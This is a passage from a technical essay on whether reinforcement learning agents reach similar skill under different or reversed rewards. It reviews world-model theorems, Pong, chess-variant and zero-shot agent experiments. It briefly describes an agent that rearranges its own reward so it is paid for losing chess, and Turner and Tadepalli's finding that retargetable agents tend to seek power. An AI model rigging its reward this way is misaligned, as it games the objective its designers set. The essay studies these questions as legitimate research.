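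Barreto and colleagues address this by storing several policies and judging each action by whichever policy would do best afterwards. An agent that also stores "always move left" calculates that moving left from cell 3 is worth 9. Its skill under a new reward depends on which policies it has stored, and so partly on which rewards it was trained on earlier.

The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. With one feature per state, every reward on states qualifies, but this takes as many features as there are states. If 10 features describe 100 states, a reward that assigns each state an independent random number will almost certainly not qualify. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, point out that in continuous environments, even simple rewards for being close to a target would require infinitely many features.

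### What an agent good at many goals must know

Engineers can choose to give an agent a world model or successor features. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what any agent must contain to succeed at many goals, however it was designed or trained.

The analysis covers goal-conditioned policies, which take a description of the goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a switch, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of items in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent must achieve a goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. For example, if the best possible policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

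Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who can only watch how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error in estimating P is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.033 for goals of depth 501. Long goals can make up for poor performance. Even with δ = 0.9, P can be estimated to within 0.1 from the behavior of an agent that handles goals of depth 501.

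The proof shows how to estimate probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a pull on a lever is to open a door, which then closes again. The observer gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 25 pulls, or press a green button and then have it open more than k times. The agent's first press shows which result it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, an ideal agent presses green when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more, so the observer estimates 7/25, or 0.28. The goal has depth 51 because each of the 25 pulls adds two items and the button adds one.

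The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must see the full state and must not choose its actions at random. It needs to be competent only at the goals used in the proof, not at every goal of that depth.

The agent may not know about rare events. If P is 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and depth 501, the error bound is about 0.002, which is larger than P, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. Agents that seek only immediate outcomes don't need to know any of the probabilities. Suppose a button and a lever are equally likely to open a door on the next step. Either choice is optimal, whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the chance from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract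 any information about the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

They also tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities on average. For goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.066 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the test shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that model-free training produces one.

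Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose actions at random if δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the red and green buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 for depth 51 and 0.046 for depth 501 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, each goal needs to offer a choice between only two sequences, whereas the original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives.

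The other extension covers agents that can't see the full state. It applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. Such an agent needs knowledge only to choose a button, and can then satisfy the goals as well as possible by moving at random. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail, because a completely blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its surroundings.

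These theorems support the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis within the environments they cover. An observer who recovers an accurate model of the environment from a capable agent can combine it with a search procedure and any reward function defined on the environment's states. This produces a new agent with a new goal, much like Armstrong's Oracle with a goal attached. The theorems don't show that the original agent keeps its knowledge in a separate part, or that it would do well at a goal unlike those it can already handle. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

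### Recovering the environment from Q-values

Letcher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that learn Q-values, and count how many reward functions those Q-values must cover. Ordinary learning uses the Bellman equation to find Q-values that fit the environment. They instead use the equation to look for an environment that fits the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards.

The corridor shows how this works with a single reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded in cell 5 and acts as well as possible. Landing in cells 1 to 5 is worth 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 respectively, counting the immediate reward and 0.9 times the value of the cell. The Q-values in cell 3 are, as before, 7.29 for moving left, 8.1 for staying and 9 for moving right. Matching these Q-values to the values of landing in each cell shows that the actions lead to cells 2, 3 and 4. The Q-values therefore contain information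 about moving left that the policy "always move right" does not.

The method fails when the reward is in cell 3. Landing in cell 2 and landing in cell 4 are then both worth 9, so an observer can't tell which cell a left move leads to. Adding a small random amount to each cell's reward would almost certainly break the tie. Letcher and colleagues prove that in any finite deterministic environment, all but a negligible set of reward functions are each enough on their own. A reward function that gives each state an independent random value is enough with probability 1, so arbitrary rewards are more informative here than regular ones.

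When actions have uncertain outcomes, each reward function supplies only one equation about several unknown probabilities. More unknowns then call for more rewards.

| Environment | Reward functions that suffice for exact Q-values |
|---|---|
| Finite, no chance | 1 |
| Finite, at most N possible outcomes per action | N − 1 if the observer knows which outcomes are possible, otherwise 2N − 1 |
| Finite, any outcome possible | As many as there are states |
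| Continuous, no chance | Finitely many for some smooth rewards; targets covering the whole space for rewards that pay only near a target |
| Continuous, with chance | A continuous range of targets, proved only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal |

The finite rows apply to almost all choices of reward functions. In a slippery corridor of 100 cells, a move might take the agent one cell left, one cell right or nowhere. Two reward functions would be enough for an observer who knew that moves were limited in this way, and five for one who didn't. If a move could lead to any cell, the observer would need 100. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which no single reward function is enough, even if the observer knows the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

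If two agents learn accurate Q-values for unrelated random rewards in the same finite, deterministic environment, an observer could recover the same world model from both. In that sense, what they know about the world doesn't depend on their goals. But neither agent can use that knowledge to pursue the other's goal.

The accuracy condition is also demanding, because the observer needs good Q-values for every action in every state, including actions that a trained agent rarely takes. If the rewards are too similar, small errors in the Q-values can cause large errors in the recovered probabilities. Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate models in experiments that did not meet the theorems' conditions, so these conditions may be stricter than necessary in practice.

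### Retargetable training

These theorems about recovering a model all start with an agent that already has accurate values or broad competence. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines a property that the training process itself can have. The property applies to any procedure that takes adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Such a procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every case where it favours A into one where it favours B.

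Their example is a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest reward is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because if the ghost has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's sends the player to the cherry. A procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable.

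Retargetability requires little skill. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the definition, because it never favours the ghost over the two fruits combined. The property is therefore much weaker than premise 1, since it requires only that the reward can change the direction of behaviour, not that the procedure pursues each target equally well.

Changing the reward does not always retarget a training process to a different outcome. Turner and Tadepalli consider the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with rewards for the items that the player is carrying at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however these rewards are rearranged. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because they discover more of the alternatives that a reward might favour.

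The behaviour of retargetable agents can show strong regularities even when their goals are arbitrary. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, and in four of them the best choice is a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this counting argument to conclude that retargetable procedures tend to choose whatever keeps more options open, such as staying alive.

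Richens and colleagues assume agents with broad competence, but their theorem does not establish that training can produce them. They argue that training an agent that generalises to a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Someone who thinks learning such a model is infeasible can accept the theorem and still doubt that such agents will exist.

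An observer who recovered an agent's world model also couldn't tell from it what the agent wants. In Richens and colleagues' setting, the agent is given a goal each time and acts on it. An agent with no aims beyond the current instruction could behave exactly like one that follows instructions as a means to some final goal of its own, and both would then yield the same world model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer goals from behaviour, starting from a known environment and working back to the reward. Even when the environment is known, as Richens and colleagues note, the optimal policy in a single environment isn't enough to determine the reward fully, so an observer would need to know how the agent acts in several.

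## Experiments that change or reverse the reward and train again

The theorems do not show whether training reaches similar skill under different rewards. The most direct test is to train a new agent with the same learning method and environment but a different reward function. If premise 1 is right, the new agent should become about as skilled as the old one.

### Pong with different payoffs

In the video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past their opponent. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play it. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, here from raw screen images. Every pair had the same network design, settings and amount of training (12.5 million time steps).

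The pairs of players differed only in ρ, the payoff for scoring, which the experimenters set at nine values from +1 to −1. The player who missed the ball always received −1. The game is ordinary competitive Pong when ρ = 1, but when ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so they do best by keeping it in play. The table gives averages over ten games after training, and for rally length it also gives the spread.

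| Payoff for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
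| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Agents that move at random almost never hit the ball, so every pair learned something. The most cooperative pairs could sometimes keep a rally going almost forever by holding both paddles at the top edge of the screen and knocking the ball straight across. They didn't manage this in every rally, which is why the spread in the last two rows is so large.

After each point, the player who scored must press a button to restart the game. Agents with a positive reward for scoring often pressed it, while those with a reward of zero or less avoided it, because further play could only lower their total reward. Their games restarted by accident, since the experimenters made 1% of moves in the test games random. With four possible commands, a random serve should come about once every 400 frames, which is close to the serving times Tampuu and colleagues measured.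 During training, at least 5% of moves were random, so accidental serves kept giving the agents practice. Without them, a cooperative pair could have avoided every loss by never starting a rally, and would have had little reason to learn to sustain one.

The study shows clearly that one learning method can produce very different behaviour when a single reward changes. It is weaker evidence that the pairs were equally skilled. A long rally is the whole aim for cooperative agents but only a by-product of good defence for competitive ones, so 655 hits against 7 doesn't mean the cooperative pair was ninety times better. Average returns don't measure skill in competitive Pong either, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and a pair of beginners and a pair of experts would both average zero.

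The figures are hard to interpret. For example, the short rallies around ρ = 0 could mean that agents with a weak incentive learned to defend less well. But a player who scores at ρ = 0 can then delay serving, and it can't lose a point until play restarts. That gives it a reason to attack, which would also shorten rallies.

The environment wasn't quite fixed either. The other player is part of each agent's environment, and changing the payoff also changed how that player behaved. Cooperative agents practised with a partner that was trying to return the ball gently, which competitive agents never had.

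### What a minus sign does

Tampuu and colleagues also considered rewarding both players every time the ball went out, which is the fully cooperative reward with its sign reversed. They left this scheme out because they did not expect interesting behaviour. Players could earn the reversed reward just by serving and letting the ball go by, without learning to track it through hundreds of hits as the cooperative reward requires.

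Multiplying every reward by −1 also multiplies every policy's return by −1, so the ranking of policies reverses and the worst policy becomes the best. The skill needed for the reversed task therefore depends on how hard it is to do as badly as possible at the original. On the normalised scale, the best behaviour under the reversed reward is as far above random behaviour as the worst behaviour under the original reward is below it.

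Reversing the reward in the five-cell corridor, where the reward is in cell 5, makes the task much easier, since an agent can then get a perfect score by standing still. The gap between random and best behaviour shrinks from 7.36 to 1.64. There are 243 ways to assign one of three moves to each of the five cells. For an agent starting in cell 3, only 18 of these policies earn the full return under the original reward. Under the reversed reward 216 do, so a policy picked at random has an 89% chance of a perfect score.

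Other reversals leave the task equally hard. Suppose the five cells give rewards of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The best policy heads right and gets a return of 19. After the signs are reversed, the best policy heads left and also gets 19. In both cases, random behaviour gets 0 and 18 of the 243 policies are optimal. If a learning method succeeds in both directions, that is evidence that its skill doesn't depend on which direction the reward favours. In the lopsided case, the second success would be almost no evidence of this.

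In a competitive game, reversing the reward can make the task easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding which colour it plays. Normally the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. It does better by making the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning when the opponent is trying to win. If the opponent were also trying to lose, each player would have to force the other to win, and losing would take skill.

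### Running forwards and backwards

Running is closer to the fair kind of reversal. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) used two simulated robots, a "cheetah" that moves in a flat plane and a four-legged "ant" that moves in three dimensions. In one set of tasks, the reward was the robot's speed either forward or backward, so standing still satisfies neither reward.

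The experiment used a method called MAML to train one starting policy for both directions, rather than a separate runner for each. MAML searches for a policy that a few small updates can adapt to any task in a set. For each update, the cheetah had 20 attempts of 200 steps, and the ant had 40. Across the running tasks, which also included matching a target speed, the robots performed well after two or three updates. Policies that started from random weights did much worse after the same number of updates. Finn and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining, which trains a policy on all the tasks before adapting it to one, and in some cases this was worse than starting from random weights.

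So a little further training can turn a single network's skill towards either of two opposite goals. But MAML had prepared the starting policy for exactly those two goals, so the result doesn't show how easily an agent trained only to run forwards could learn to run backwards. It also doesn't show whether separately trained runners would end up equally fast, since the policies with random weights served only as a baseline for early progress.

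Deleu and Bengio (2018) used the same set-up in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* but looked at the two directions separately. The cheetah's starting policy was already significantly better at running backwards than forwards, and an update improved its backward running only a little. The ant's starting policy had no such bias and improved equally in both directions. They conclude that the cheetah's starting policy had specialised in the backward task.

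There are at least two possible reasons for that. Unlike the ant's body, the cheetah's differs from front to back, so running backwards may be an easier problem for it. Or the starting policy, which had to be within reach of both goals, may have ended up nearer one of them by chance. Training many cheetahs from scratch in each direction would help to separate these explanations. An average over the two directions would have hidden the difference, which may be an exception to premise 1.

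### Chess with other ways to win

Board games allow a cleaner change, because the experimenter can change the rule for who wins without changing the legal moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the likely result, and a search procedure uses the rules to look ahead. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on nine chess variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, with the same settings and a million training steps for each.

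Eight of the variants change the environment by changing which moves are legal, for example by banning castling. The ninth changes only the reward for games that end in stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Stalemate is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins.

The new reward affected play. With one second per move, White's average score rose from 51.8% in ordinary chess to 53.0%, and stalemate decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner. That share is inflated because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have forced checkmate, as both earned the same reward. White's score measures how balanced the game is and can't be used to measure strength, since two equally weak players might also score about 50% each.

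Tomašev and colleagues had no established opponents against which to rate the trained systems. They thought it reasonable to assume that the systems were of similar strength, because most of the rule changes were minor, and they relied on the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, to assess the quality of play. The change is also small, which limits what the experiment can show about goals in general. A large advantage in pieces helps a player to force stalemate as well as checkmate, so most of what is worth learning stays the same.

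Antichess departs much further from ordinary chess, in its other rules as well as its aim. A player wins by losing every piece or by having no legal move left. A player who can capture must do so, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take, so there is no check and no castling. *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant* (Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a small AlphaZero-style engine for the game.

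Antichess requires players to capture when they can, because otherwise a player could refuse every piece on offer and the opponent would have no way to get rid of them. This rule makes antichess a different game, in which losing pieces is difficult, so it doesn't show what happens when someone negates the reward for chess.

The Chalmers students trained their best version for 20 hours on about 196,000 positions and measured its Elo rating in a tournament of 672 games. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%.

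| Player | Positions searched per move | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the trained network | 2,048 | 1,023 |
| Search alone | 2,048 | 990 |
| Search alone | 512 | 747 |
| Search guided by the trained network | 512 | 737 |
| Random moves | None | 346 |

Every player started at 800, so these ratings only compare the players with one another. At the larger search size, the network's 33-point lead implies an expected score of about 55% against search alone. At the smaller size, the network made no useful difference. Nearly all the strength came from a search procedure that was given the rules and the new winning condition. The comparison also favors the network, because both players searched the same number of positions even though each position took about 27 times as long with the network. Against Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, the best version beat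 level 2 and lost to level 3. Algeskog and colleagues say that more training would have improved the network, so the results of this small project don't show how well such a system could play antichess.

MultiAra, a larger project, covers eight kinds of chess played on the website Lichess, including antichess. According to Czech (2021), *CrazyAra, ClassicAra, MultiAra 0.9.5 release*, its networks first learned from games people played on the site between 2013 and 2020, and reinforcement learning then improved all but one of them. Its antichess player therefore owes part of its skill to human examples. Czech gives no antichess rating and refers readers to Maximilian Gehrke's master's thesis for a preliminary comparison with Fairy-Stockfish. Lichess' *Release of MultiAra and Working With CrazyAra Engines* puts MultiAra 350 Elo points ahead of its rivals at Horde, another of the eight games.

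Garfinkel guessed that Deep Blue with a minus sign would be worse at losing than it was at winning, but still pretty capable. The antichess engines don't test this directly, because their makers built them for antichess from the start. The closest match is the Chalmers search without a network. It looks ahead by playing out possible games, a procedure that contains no preference for one result over another, and it easily beat random play once it had the antichess winning condition. That fits Garfinkel's view that some skill would survive. However, Deep Blue also had rules for judging positions, and the antichess results don't show how well rules made for winning would work in a program meant to lose.

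Garfinkel's guess also depends on the opponent. Against someone playing to win, a reversed Deep Blue might lose every game. That would be a better record at losing than the original had at winning, but it would be little evidence of the program's ability. The program would face a real contest only against someone who was also trying to lose.

### How much these comparisons can show

The best feature of the Pong and AlphaZero experiments is that the learning method was not tuned separately for each reward. The training data still differed, because agents learn from situations that their own behaviour brings about. A Pong agent that avoids serving sees fewer rallies than one that serves at once. This difference is an effect of the reward, not a mistake in the design, but it means that agents trained for the same number of steps can get very different amounts of useful practice.

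Since the Pong (2015) and AlphaZero (2020) experiments, work that varies the reward in a fixed environment has tended to address a narrower question. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received feedback on the direction and size of every move, while the other lost 1 point per step whatever it did. Both received 100 points on reaching the target. The agent with less feedback learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with several reward functions kept a simulated electricity grid running for almost the same time, although some still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

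In both cases the agents had the same task, and the researchers judged them all by how well they did it. The results suggest that agents can end up just as skilled when a designer expresses the goal differently, but they aren't evidence that this holds when the goal itself changes.

The older experiments change the goal, but they cover few goals. The nine Pong payoffs lie on a single line between two recognisable games, so they count for much less than nine independent tests. The other goals are two running directions, one new value for stalemate, and antichess. Each goal can be described in a sentence, and the experimenters chose none of them at random.

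The researchers also chose tasks that their methods could learn. Tampuu and colleagues considered only games that a deep Q-network could already play above human level in single-player mode. They ruled out *Wizard of Wor* because it requires navigating mazes, which the method couldn't master, and chose Pong partly because agents learn it fairly quickly. Algeskog and colleagues picked antichess because it has fewer positions to learn than most chess variants and so needs less computing power. These choices make sense for studying cooperation or finishing a student project, but they exclude the rewards that agents were most likely to fail to learn.

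Selecting rewards this way can remove most of the evidence a success provides. In the earlier illustration, ten successes with randomly drawn rewards raised confidence in the claim about training from 50% to about 98%. If experimenters instead tried only rewards they expected to work, each success might have a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. With these figures, which are also invented, ten successes would raise confidence from 50% to only about 63%.

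## Experiments with one agent that accepts any goal

Researchers test whether the same knowledge can serve many goals by training a single network that takes a goal as input, then changing the goal without changing the network. The most ambitious version is zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent must perform well on a reward function revealed only after training.

### How a goal gets into the network

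In the five-cell corridor, an ordinary agent stores fifteen Q-values, one for each action in each cell. An agent that also accepts a target cell needs 75, fifteen for each of the five possible targets. Larger environments have too many targets for a table, so a neural network replaces it and takes both the state and the goal as inputs. What the network learns about one goal can then carry over to similar ones. Researchers call the function it learns a universal value function. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) traces the general framework to work by Schaul and colleagues in 2015.

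Early in training most attempts fail, and a failed attempt gives the agent nothing to learn from. Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, solves this by relabelling failures. Suppose the corridor agent sets out for cell 5 but wanders left and ends in cell 2. The method stores the walk as a successful attempt to reach cell 2 and trains the agent on it. This works because a move leads to the same cell whatever goal the agent had. When Frans and colleagues pick a training goal for a stored state, they use a later state from the same run half the time, a random state from the data 30% of the time, and the stored state itself the remaining 20%.

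Target states are a narrow kind of goal, though. They can't describe "keep moving north," for example, which has no end point. Designers can instead define a wider family of tasks and a code for describing them, as DeepMind's XLand project did in 2021 to train agents over a very large space of tasks. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, object that a fixed encoding of tasks limits such methods to environments designed for it. They used neural networks as the reward functions, since a large enough network can represent almost any function of what the agent observes.

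Meier and Mujika's system trains a chain of policies instead of one policy for all its goals. Each policy starts from what the previous one learned and trains on a harder reward. In one maze, the chain reached the far corner after roughly 40 rewards, while random wandering would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to get there. When Meier and Mujika removed any one of three mechanisms for passing on knowledge, learning stalled after 19 to 29 rewards on average. Skill gained under one reward can therefore make another reward learnable, an effect that does not show up in comparisons where every agent is trained from scratch.

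Forward-backward representations come closer to accepting any reward. They extend successor features, which summarise future behaviour so that an agent can evaluate its old policy under a new reward, and they learn the features instead of having a designer choose them. Touati and colleagues describe two networks. The forward network, F, takes the current state, an action and a task code z, a short list of numbers. The backward network, B, takes a possible future state. Multiplying their outputs entry by entry and adding the products gives an estimate of how often the agent will visit that state if it takes the action and then follows the policy for z. Training needs no rewards, only records of which state followed each action.

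When a reward function arrives, the agent computes

z = average of r(s)·B(s) over a sample of states s

and then always takes the action for which F·z is largest. If the estimates of future visits were exact, this would be the best policy for every reward function. In practice z has a fixed length (50 numbers in most of Touati and colleagues' experiments), and the agent can be exactly right only for rewards that 50 features can express.

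Touati and colleagues note that two features, the sine and cosine of a cell's angle, are enough for an agent to reach any cell on a ring of 100. With these features, a target cell is represented as a reward that peaks at the target and falls off smoothly on both sides, so the agent always takes the shorter way round. If the reward is instead 1 in two cells exactly opposite each other and 0 elsewhere, their contributions to the task vector z cancel. z is then zero, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. The agent can reach each of these cells when it is the only target, but it cannot represent a reward function that rewards both equally.

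Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward agents with specialists, each trained on a single reward from the same recorded experience. Across 13 tasks in four simulated environments, the forward-backward agents reached on average 81% of the specialists' score. The tasks were reaching 20 places in a maze and movements such as standing, running, flipping and jumping. The best alternative method of choosing features reached 74%.

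### Functional reward encoding, step by step

Frans and colleagues wanted to drop the requirement that rewards be weighted sums of features. Their method, functional reward encoding, describes a reward function to the agent through example states, each paired with its reward. The agent trains on a fixed set of recorded movements with no reward labels.

1. Draw a reward function at random. A third of the time it is a goal-reaching reward, which is −1 on every step until the agent arrives at a chosen state. A third of the time it is a random linear function, which multiplies each number in the state by a random weight between −1 and 1 and adds the results, with about nine in ten weights set to zero at random. Otherwise it is a small neural network with random settings, whose output stays between −1 and 1.
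2. Score 32 recorded states with this function. An encoder network turns the 32 scored states into a task code z, ignoring their order.
3. Show a decoder network z and eight other states, and have it predict their rewards. The two networks train together to make these predictions accurate. A penalty on the information in z pushes the encoder to keep only what helps.
4. Freeze the encoder and train the policy. In each round, draw new reward functions, encode them, and use an ordinary value-learning method on the recorded movements, with z as an extra input and the drawn function supplying the rewards.
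5. At test time, score 32 states with the new reward function, encode them, and let the policy act.

Step 4 extends the idea behind hindsight replay. A recorded step can serve as training data for any reward function, because the reward the step would have earned under that function can be calculated afterwards.

The method can't accept every reward function. If every state had an independent random value, 32 scored states would give no information about the rest, and no short code could represent the whole function. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their choice of random functions is somewhat ad hoc.

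They tested the method on the simulated ant in a maze, the cheetah, a two-legged body called the walker, and a robot arm in a kitchen. The table compares it with forward-backward representations and a method trained only to reach goals. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Task family | Functional reward encoding | Forward-backward | Trained only to reach goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: reach a place | 48.8 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
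| Ant: move in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | – |
| Ant: random noise rewards | 21.3 | 9.7 | – |
| Ant: three set paths | 63.8 | 46.8 | – |
| Walker: reach a state | 94 | 58 | 92 |
| Walker: walk or run | 34 | 64 | – |
| Cheetah: reach a state | 58 | 1 | 100 |
| Cheetah: walk or run, either way | 20 | 51 | – |
| Kitchen: seven household tasks | 66 | 3 | 59 |
| All, each environment counting equally | 57 | 24 | – |

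The overall scores of 57 and 24 hide a reversal. Forward-backward agents did roughly twice as well as their rivals at walking and running, and very badly at reaching places in the ant maze. So the kinds of goal a general agent is good at depend partly on the way it represents goals. (The 24 is also hard to square with Touati and colleagues' 81%. Their figure is relative to specialists and comes from other tasks, and Frans and colleagues ran the competing method with its published code instead of rebuilding it on their own network.)

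### Does the spread count against similar skill?

Functional reward encoding scores between 20 and 94 depending on the task family. Within the ant maze alone, where the body, the walls and the recorded data are the same, scores range from 21 to 64. This spread is some evidence against the view that training can reach almost any goal equally well, but it isn't decisive. Frans and colleagues did not train a specialist agent on each reward, so a low score might mean that no agent could do much better.

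The noise rewards, for which a procedural noise generator assigned values to places in the maze, are the closest thing in the table to arbitrary goals, but their scores are the hardest to interpret. The best score was 27.3, from a method with an unfair advantage, since it tried ten learned behaviours in the maze and kept the most successful. Perhaps much higher scores aren't possible, or perhaps the agent never identified the goal. Its inputs divide the maze into 32 by 32 squares, so 32 scored states cover at most 3% of them. That is plenty to convey "go north" but may be too little to convey an irregular patchwork. In that case the score would measure how well the agent identified the goal as much as how well it could achieve it.

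A further experiment avoids some of these problems. Frans and colleagues trained ant agents on different subsets of the random rewards, using the same recorded data and amount of training for each.

| Rewards used in training | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Noise | Set paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 |
| Goal-reaching only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 |
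| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 |
| Neural network only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 |

All the agents learned from the same recordings of an ant walking through a maze, but their skills depended on the rewards they had trained on. An agent that was good at reaching places could barely head in a given direction, which sounds easier to a person. The recordings contained the necessary information, but learning from them to pursue one family of goals did not teach an agent to pursue another.

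Frans and colleagues conclude that their encoding can combine families of rewards without losing performance. Their results support this for moving in a direction, where the all-round agent matched the agent trained on linear rewards, but not for reaching places, where the all-round agent scored 48.8 and the goal-reaching agent 66.0. The all-round agent had spent only a third as much of its training on goal-reaching, so longer training might close the gap. It would then have needed a good deal of extra training to match the specialist at reaching places, but none to match the specialist at moving in a direction.

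### Humanoids, and a proper set of specialists

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to control a simulated human figure with 69 control inputs, which is much harder to control than the bodies Frans and colleagues used. They call the agent a behavioural foundation model because, like a large language model, it learns from unlabelled data and then takes prompts. A prompt can be a reward function, a pose to adopt or a movement to copy. They tested the agent on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 movements that it had not seen in training. For every reward and pose, they also trained a separate specialist from scratch with TD3, which provides a comparison that Frans and colleagues lack.

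The agent uses forward-backward representations and also learns to imitate human movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues added the imitation because they had found that the plain method, with a code of limited length, has little basis for favouring some policies over others and can end up learning only a few, which do badly on the tasks people care about. They gave the agent 29 hours of human motion capture and rewarded it for moving in ways that a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. During training, 60% of the task codes came from human movements, 20% from states the agent had visited, and only 20% were drawn at random.

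| Kind of prompt | Measure | Base agent, as a share of the specialists' score | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards | Return | 61% | 72% |
| 50 poses | Closeness to the pose over time | 69% | 84% |
| 50 poses | Reaching the pose at all | 48% | 67% |
| 990 unseen movements | Copying the whole movement | 88% | 89% |

The larger agent has 288 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the smaller one. It came closer to the specialists on rewards and poses but hardly any closer on copying, so part of the gap comes from limited capacity.

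The averages hide wide variation between tasks. The base agent earned 90% of the specialist's return when holding a crawling position, but only 8% when crawling forward at speed. It earned 73% to 80% when turning about one axis of the body and 1% to 3% when turning about another. On one task it beat the specialist by 32%. An episode lasts 300 steps and each step earns at most 1. The specialist that crawled at speed earned 292, so a low limit on achievable returns does not explain the failures here.

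Nine of the rewards allow an especially clean comparison because they differ only in where the figure's hands should be. In each, the goal is to stand still with each hand at a low, medium or high position. One might therefore expect an agent that can achieve one of these goals to achieve them all.

| Controller | Lowest return over the nine hand positions | Highest return |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist trained for each position | 264 | 274 |
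| One agent prompted with each position | 75 | 270 |
| A planner with the exact simulator | 8 | 195 |

The specialists, each trained separately, were almost equally good at all nine tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues kept the best of five runs for each, which raises the specialists' scores and probably makes them more even. The single agent matched the specialist when both hands were low, as in ordinary standing, and did worst when one hand was at medium height and the other high, a position people presumably spend little time in. Tirinzoni and colleagues also say that the agent struggles with tasks far from the motion-capture data, such as movements on the ground.

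The planner could predict exactly how the body would respond to any action, but it looked only 32 steps ahead, about a second, and evaluated a limited number of plans. Because its search was incomplete, its skill varied with the reward. It matched the specialist at moving forward with its hips low but earned only 3% of the specialist's return for holding both hands high. It also took at least 30 minutes to run one ten-second episode, compared with 12 seconds for the prompted agent.

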